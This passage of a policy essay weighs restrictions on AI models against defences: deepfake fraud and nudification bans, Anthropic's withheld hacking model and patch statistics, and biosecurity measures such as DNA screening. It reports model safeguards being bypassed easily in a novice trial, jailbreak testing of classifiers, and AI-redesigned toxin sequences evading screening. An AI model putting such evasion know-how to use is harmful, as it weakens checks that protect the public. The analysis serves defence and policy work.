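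These protections are weakest when the victim pays in cash or cryptocurrency, and a refund doesn't take away the shame or fear that many victims feel. A rule like Britain's wouldn't have covered Arup, which is too large to qualify and lost far more than the limit. For ordinary bank transfers, though, good defences greatly reduce what society would gain by restricting voice-copying models. These models also have good uses, such as producing speech for people who have lost their voices.

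### Sexual images of real people

AI-made sexual images of real people are much harder to defend against. The harm begins when someone makes or shares the image, and it can humiliate the person shown even if viewers know it is fake. Software that detects fakes therefore helps less than it would against fraud. A website can delete its copy, but not the copies on other people's phones.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. The 50 include eight members, all women, for whom they found live manipulated images, and another 22 who appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait.

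According to Shultz and colleagues, EU rules failed these women because they applied only after the harm, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites that are often offshore. The United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. A deadline limits how far an image spreads, but an image that takes seconds to make and copy can still spread widely within two days.

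### The EU returns to the tools

Euronews (2026) reported in May that the EU had previously treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency. On 2 December 2026, the EU began restricting the tools that make them, when a ban on AI "nudification" tools started to apply under its AI Act. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is not nearly enough.

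The EU ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban affects general-purpose tools too. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards against such material before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

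Regulators probably can't stop some uses. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. A teenager who makes a picture of a classmate at home may therefore fall outside the ban, although other laws may apply. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems from the ban, but regulators can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and suitable models aren't hard to find. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a watchdog's tests in July, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain instruction.

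Public websites are easier to reach, but *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation with Benjamin Shultz, found that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited sites on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The investigators gave ten sites an AI-generated photograph, because using a real person's without consent would have done the harm they were investigating. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Most sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

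One morning is too soon to judge the ban, because enforcement had barely started. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that only one of the ten sites had apparently gone offline, and that it was governed by Estonian law. This fits the worry that sites outside the EU will be harder to close.

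Regulators might do better to focus on the companies these sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from large companies such as Cloudflare and Google. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and the companies that register site names to be required to check whom they serve. The Commission has started in that direction by asking Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of these apps. Enforcement could then fall largely on a few companies, instead of on thousands of victims reporting one picture at a time. Determined users could still run an open-weight model themselves, and at least two of the sites already used a model they labelled as Qwen, which is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But millions of visits to simple websites suggest that many users want something easy, and some of them would probably give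 up if it took more effort.

Restriction and adaptation are both weak against sexual images once capable models are public. The best remaining chance of preventing harm is to make the tools less convenient.

### Four harms compared

In the table, "good" means that a criterion favours defenders. The scores are rough judgements. Those for fraud assume payment by bank transfer, and those for biological attack assume a disease that spreads between people. The scores for cyberattack would be worse for a power grid than for an office network.

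| Criterion | Impersonation fraud | Sexual images | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Good: banks can add checks centrally | Poor: copies spread before removal | Mixed: quick repairs, slow installation | Poor: vaccines and stockpiles take time |
| Shared use | Mixed: AI can flag odd payments | Poor: no use to the person shown | Good: owners can find their own flaws | Mixed: AI may help to design treatments |
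| Number of actors | Good: mainly banks | Mixed: few app stores, many small sites | Mixed: few software makers, many users | Mixed: few DNA suppliers, but everyone in an outbreak |
| Reversibility | Good: banks can refund money | Poor | Mixed: backups help, but stolen data stays stolen | Poor |
| Cost of one success | Good: usually limited | Mixed: severe, but usually for one person | Mixed: from trivial to deadly | Poor: potentially catastrophic |
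| Detection and tracing | Mixed: records exist, but money moves fast | Poor: private copies stay hidden | Mixed: finding a break-in is easier than finding the culprit | Poor: symptoms appear after infection |

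## Did holding back a model skilled at hacking give defenders useful time?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. It gave defenders access instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is the clearest test so far of using a restriction to gain time. The defenders had the specific job of finding and repairing flaws in important software, and Anthropic has published counts of how much of it they have done.

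### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

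Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach this level soon. It therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

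Anthropic hoped to give defenders a lasting advantage, but it also wrote that the defensive work might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. The head start could therefore cover only part of that work. Anthropic also wanted to release models of this class eventually, and needed the time to first develop safeguards that would stop customers from using them for attacks.

### From suspected flaws to repairs

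Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many depend on volunteers, known as *maintainers*, to repair them. The counts for open-source software fall quickly from one step to the next.

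| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a flaw of any severity | 23,019 |
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked the flaw | 1,752 |
| They found that it was real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

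Maintainers had thus patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The steps overlap a little, because nobody had checked 175 of the 530 reports. Anthropic sometimes sent these directly when maintainers asked for them, relying on the model's own rating. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported.

There were few patches partly because only 45 days had passed since the launch, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. But it acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

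For each suspected flaw, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a repair. AI had made finding flaws much easier, but these later steps still depended on a limited number of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

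They do seem to have patched the worst flaws first. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted that day's totals for flaws of every severity as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 1,066 lesser ones, of which 22, or about 2%, were patched.

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who owns the code. A company can assign its own engineers to a flaw as soon as it finds one, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer to receive and act on a private report.

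The Claude Security customers did all this with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. For these customers, at least, limited access to the stronger model had not been delaying repairs.

### The June release

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

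A week later Anthropic decided that the safeguards were ready and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check users' requests and pass those about hacking and some other dangerous subjects to a less capable model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would defeat the safeguards generally, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test. Glasswing's members could use Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

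The June release therefore replaced one restriction with a narrower one. Ordinary customers gained access to most of the model's capabilities, while defenders kept their lead in hacking as long as the classifiers worked and no rival model was available. Anthropic could also reverse the release because it had kept the weights. It later suspended both models and then restored them.

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many flaws had been fixed by 9 June. The last public count, 97 patches for 1,596 reports, was eighteen days old. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who has tracked the project since April, found that Anthropic did not update its public list of flaws again until late summer (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

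Even the early repairs had little time to reach users. Landolt and colleagues assumed in their model that users take nine weeks to install a patch, and the release came nine weeks after the launch. At that rate, users would only just have installed a patch published on the first day.

In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks, and moved Glasswing's members into the least restricted one (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 simulated hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for the tier meant for defensive work, and none for the tier whose members may test systems by attacking them.

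### The count in November

Anthropic didn't control how long the head start lasted. By May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In August, Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers roughly comparable to Mythos Preview. If he is right, defenders had about four months before anyone could download such a model. Around the end of that period, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in open-source software.

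Anthropic (2026) published its latest dashboard figures on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity and come from all its models. The May totals below have roughly the same scope.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

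The share of reports with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers patched three or four flaws a day before and after the late-summer update. At that pace, they would need three to four years to work through the reports open in November. The real backlog may be smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some will turn out to be mistaken.

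Garrity's assessment is much harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September. Those 217 are 0.6% of everything the models flagged. The percentage is misleading, because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven. The ledger also doesn't match the dashboard, where the number of patches rose by 208 over the same two months. Garrity had pointed out a similar mismatch in September. Until Anthropic explains it, outsiders can't fully confirm the company's figure of 629.

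His point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

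For example, Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 he had looked at, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, leaving nine undecided. Experts have examined curl unusually closely for years, so other projects probably contain more real flaws for a scan to find. But exaggerated severity ratings are a problem beyond curl, and volunteers who trust them may drop more urgent work. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

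In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW, 2026). The grants will fund patching, work to automate it, and software designs that rule out whole types of attack. Credits buy the use of AI models, so they help most with the steps that AI can do well. But The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

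These open-source figures describe the slowest part of the effort. Anthropic says its partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and it expects the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. Those flaws were verified but not necessarily repaired. If the partners repaired their own code even roughly as fast as Mozilla did, though, most of the benefit of the head start is in software that the public dashboard doesn't cover.

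### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic said?

If Mythos Preview was no better than the models already on sale, withholding it gained nobody any time. Outsiders could not easily check, because Anthropic had restricted the model and most of the flaws were still secret. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but objected that nobody outside could evaluate the model or tell how much people had helped it. Public records were little help at first, because an early check by VulnCheck found only one entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, that explicitly credited Glasswing.

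Anthropic's partial answer is a system of commitments, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Anthropic runs its description of each flaw through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. It publishes the code straight away and the description later, once maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. Anyone can then run the description through the same function and check that the codes match. Changing a single word would change the code, so Anthropic can't rewrite the description unnoticed. A match proves that the company had written the description by the time it published the code, but not that the flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it.

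Independent tests give better evidence about the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the government body AISI, describes the model as a step up, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model from the same period, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who had thought the two models were equal were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

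Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview helped with finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing's members had also received up to $100 million in credits, so they may simply have searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview first scanned curl, after other AI tools had already checked the code, it found a single minor flaw.

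The model seemed to raise fewer false alarms, because a model that can build a working attack can also confirm that a flaw is real. This matters a great deal when people's time is the limit. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, mentioned the same advantage in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

Epoch AI's findings strengthen the case for keeping the model from attackers, because the model improved most clearly in the skill that attackers need most. But they also weaken the claim that defenders could do little without it. Many organisations could have started looking for flaws earlier with cheaper models, as the Claude Security customers did.

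Garrity also argues that the flaws have proved less dangerous than the launch suggested. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws that he traces to Anthropic. But attackers exploit few catalogued flaws anyway, and private reporting is meant to have a fix ready before attackers learn of a flaw, so the low number would be just as likely if the precautions had worked.

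### What the delay was worth

Some of the benefit is clear. Maintainers repaired hundreds of flaws before attackers could download a comparable model and use it to look for them. One flaw was in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview had built an attack on it that would have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine to visitors.

For open-source software, though, a longer delay would have achieved little by itself. The number of flaws that maintainers repair before attackers catch up is roughly

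r × T

where r is the number of repairs a month and T is the length of the head start in months. With about 100 repairs a month and four months, the result is 400, close to the dashboard's 421. A fifth month would have added another 100, at a time when the models were flagging several thousand new suspects a month. If maintainers had been able to make 300 repairs a month, the same extra month would have been worth three times as much. Delay and repair capacity are therefore complements in the economist's sense, at least until maintainers run out of serious flaws to fix. Anthropic provided the delay and a very large supply of flaws in April, but most of the help with repairs came later.

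Measuring the benefit properly would require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing 2026 with 2025 can't isolate the benefit, because models, budgets and public attention all changed at once. Comparing members with non-members can't either, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software matters most, and attackers are probably interested in the same ones.

Anthropic could learn more by choosing at random which of many similar open-source projects to scan first. Some have to wait anyway, because there aren't enough people to check the results. Scanning a third group with an older model on the same budget would separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effect of the money. When a comparable open-weight model appeared, researchers would count the serious flaws from each group of projects that were still present on users' machines, and then the break-ins over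 the following year.

Even this experiment would measure only what defenders gained by starting early. To find out what attackers lost by waiting, researchers would also need to know how many break-ins involved flaws that the attackers could not have found or exploited with the models they already had. Victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, so the best place to look would be developers' records of misuse, which don't exist for open-weight models.

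## Could biological defences replace limits on biological capability?

Maintainers could not repair software flaws as fast as AI found them, but they can send finished repairs to users over the internet. A vaccine against a new disease must be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone. People who favour restriction therefore expect biology to be the field where defences are most likely to arrive too late.

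### The race between an outbreak and a vaccine

A contagious disease spreads with no further effort from the attacker. If it first infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every four days, the total passes 100,000 after 40 days and three million after 60.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and 326 days later Britain authorised the first vaccine to have completed large trials. That was a record for vaccine development, but about 1.5 million people had died by then, and supplying most of the world took well over another year. In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei worries about biology because of this delay.

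This argument is about diseases that spread from person to person. A toxin, by contrast, harms only the people exposed to it, so doctors can concentrate on treating them and the total damage is limited.

The usual reply is that an attacker has a lot to do before an outbreak can start. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but argue that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Defenders can act on each of these in advance by screening orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to test the controls for gaps. If this works, the time it takes to make a vaccine matters much less.

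These barriers differ in strength. Michael O'Hanlon observes in the Brookings collection that equipment is hard to monitor because biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that helps inspectors find nuclear plants. Skill may be a weaker barrier than it sounds. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) was written for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose contributors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It argues that the simplest kind of misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that security professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

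### How much does AI help a novice?

Two experiments published in February 2026 measured what AI does to the skill barrier, and they point in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without it, and was often close to or above the experts' level. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting what they needed. AI made no clear difference on one long task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, perhaps because it had mostly helped with finding the right information.

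The other experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

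With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, though the overall trend was not statistically significant. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it.

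Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the trial participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* attributes the result to the models often giving wrong advice. Many people had instead taken the result as evidence that a chatbot can't teach someone to work with their hands. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Neither experiment tested trained biologists, who need less help.

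### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening does more than any other defence to control materials. Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to specification, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Screening software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and the supplier checks the customer's identity.

Screening was voluntary in the United States until the White House issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more *nucleotides*, the letters of the genetic code. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders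 and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and a later president could change it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the screeners, but only as far as its funding allows. Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) see other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines leave out the many already in laboratories, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back those machines but doesn't require buybacks.

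Congress could close the largest gap by requiring screening for every buyer. One Senate proposal would make screening mandatory for all companies that sell synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported mandatory screening in an open letter in June (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The rule would apply to another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

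Existing screening has serious gaps. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material of concern to a fictitious organisation, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry group committed to screening. A supplier's promise to screen is therefore weak evidence of protection, so NIST's tests matter. We can't infer from these results how the new certified suppliers will perform.

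*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, screening would stop an attacker who picked a supplier at random about 72% of the time, but it would never stop one who knew which suppliers didn't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. A law that covered every supplier would make that secrecy less important.

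### Screening for proteins that AI has redesigned

AI might also weaken screening. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar while largely preserving the protein's shape.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and submitted the results to four screening programs, not all of which could detect them reliably (*Science*, October 2025; preprint titled *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*). According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the company's scientists had first found that most of their redesigned versions of one toxin might escape screening. They then spent ten months working with suppliers and software makers on a fix. Afterwards, the programs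 caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

Nobody had made these proteins, so "most likely to work" was a computer's estimate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but stressed that turning a designed sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to disguise a protein from the repaired software while preserving its function.

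In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the repaired programs on short pieces of the redesigned proteins. Two of the four still worked well on pieces as short as the new American policy covers. At that length, the four programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One of the other two missed too many dangerous pieces and the second flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, but they acknowledge that existing screening will stop being effective if design tools learn to make working proteins with almost no resemblance to known ones. Current tools seem largely unable to do so, though no screener that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does is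 ready for use.

The repair is a good example of adaptation keeping pace. It succeeded partly because the researchers found the weakness first and a few companies could fix it quietly. Software makers will have to repeat the work as design tools improve.

### Noticing an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the response can't begin until somebody notices the disease. In the earlier example, noticing it 12 days sooner would mean one-eighth as many infections when the response began.

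Doctors can report unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can look for pathogens in patients' samples and in wastewater. A test for a particular virus won't find a new one, so public health agencies would also need to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything that is spreading. That requires regular sampling and trained staff, even in years without a crisis.

Two American assessments suggest that such a system is far from complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity governance structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic to identify failures in existing monitoring, and discusses how to build, finance and govern a better system. Health agencies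 would need continued funding from legislatures to run it.

### Masks and clean air

Masks and clean air have a big advantage over vaccines because nobody has to identify the disease first. A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, whatever they carry. Ventilation, air filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room even if the people there do nothing.

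These measures don't have to stop every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of those infections. For a disease with an R of 3, that is two-thirds. Suppose people wear good masks in 60% of risky encounters, which prevents about 57% of infections, and clean air then halves the rest. Each infected person would infect 1.29 others with masks alone and 1.5 with clean air alone, so the outbreak would keep growing in both cases. With both measures the number falls to about 0.65, and the outbreak dies out. Near this threshold the two are complements, since neither can end the outbreak without the other.

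The technology for masks and clean indoor air exists, but countries may not have enough masks in stock or enough buildings equipped to use it. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country would need for a year of severe pandemic. Governments can fix this shortage by buying reusable masks in advance and paying manufacturers to keep spare capacity. Clean indoor air depends on far more people, because each building's owner has to act. The engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings in 2023, but owners have to follow it only where a law or contract requires it. Governments would have to put the standard into building codes, or pay for the work in schools and hospitals.

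### Vaccines and treatments

In 2021, the G7 countries backed the "100 Days Mission", which aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took. Developers hope to meet this target by preparing designs for whole families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. They have not yet met it, and a vaccine ready on day 100 would still have to reach billions of people.

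In August 2025 the US health department also cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers can adapt most quickly.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for giving AI's potential benefits to biosecurity at least as much attention as its threats. AI can help scientists choose vaccine designs and look for drugs that work against many viruses. It helps less with the slower steps, since trial volunteers still need weeks to develop immunity and factories still have to make the doses. Treatments stockpiled beforehand could be available on the first day of an outbreak, but only if they happen to work against that disease.

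### Safeguards on the models

The alternative is to limit the help that AI gives, for instance by monitoring hosted models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder, a physician, notes in the commentary *Anthropic report* (2026) that there were five cases and that no law required the company to act.

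The cases show that monitoring can catch trained people, whom the experiments on novices leave out. It's unclear from them how many others Anthropic missed, or whether any of the five intended to build a weapon. The scientists could also have used an open-weight model without anyone monitoring them.

For open-weight models, the most promising safeguard is filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained several small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

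However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, so filtering would hinder an attacker who already has the right documents much less than one who needs the model to supply the information. The tests also measured knowledge of a proxy for dangerous biology, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the data left after filtering.

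A developer can reduce the burden on legitimate researchers by releasing the filtered model openly and giving approved scientists access to an unfiltered one. That would keep most of the benefits of openness, since few users of an open-weight model need advanced virology.

### Which defences could justify looser limits?

Complete screening of DNA orders could justify fewer restrictions on what general-purpose models explain about biology. If every supplier reliably checked every order and customer, a novice with excellent advice would still struggle to get the DNA, and refusals that obstruct medical students would prevent less harm. Screening would not justify releasing a tool that could design working proteins unlike any known one, because those designs would evade the screening. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so even perfect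 screening would leave other routes open.

Screening is also unlikely to be complete in time. The American policy won't be in full force until October 2027, private buyers have no date, and Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030. If a model released in 2027 gives novices substantial help in the laboratory, people will probably be able to download a similar one within months, before most of the world's suppliers screen properly. The case for limits on such models is therefore strong for the next few years, even if screening eventually works.

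Clean air in most public buildings and large stocks of masks would support looser limits on more kinds of model, including design tools, because they would also work against an airborne disease that no screener recognised. They would do little against a toxin in food or a disease that doesn't spread through the air. A determined government could stockpile masks fairly quickly, but improving the air in most buildings would take many years, and the calculation above suggests that masks alone may not be enough.

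Better surveillance can't replace a limit by itself, because detecting an outbreak protects people only if they can respond to it. Faster vaccines can't either. Even if developers met the 100-day target, the disease in the earlier example would have had time to double 25 times, enough in principle to reach almost half the people on Earth. A vaccine could justify looser limits only in a country where masks and clean air would hold the disease back until the vaccine had been developed and given to everyone.

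## What is restriction worth when other countries release similar models?

The case for limiting biological models until screening, masks and clean air are ready depends on the limits lasting that long. A government can restrict only the developers within its reach, and when a company elsewhere releases a similar model, people everywhere can download it. Some security specialists conclude that every country will end up relying on its defences, whether or not it restricts its own models.

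### Defences as the fallback

The argument starts from falling costs. As Toner points out, matching a given level of performance gets cheaper every year once somebody has reached it, so more and more developers could release a model with a given dangerous skill. One release is enough to make the skill available to everybody. Suppose a country holds its own developers back for T months, and the first comparable foreign release comes after L months. The delay that attackers face is then

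min(T, L)

which means whichever of the two is shorter. If the foreign release comes after five months, a year-long limit delays attackers by five months. For the other seven, it burdens legitimate users at home and no longer keeps the skill from attackers. A limit in the second country would make L longer, so the two countries' limits are complements, and each may achieve little without the other.

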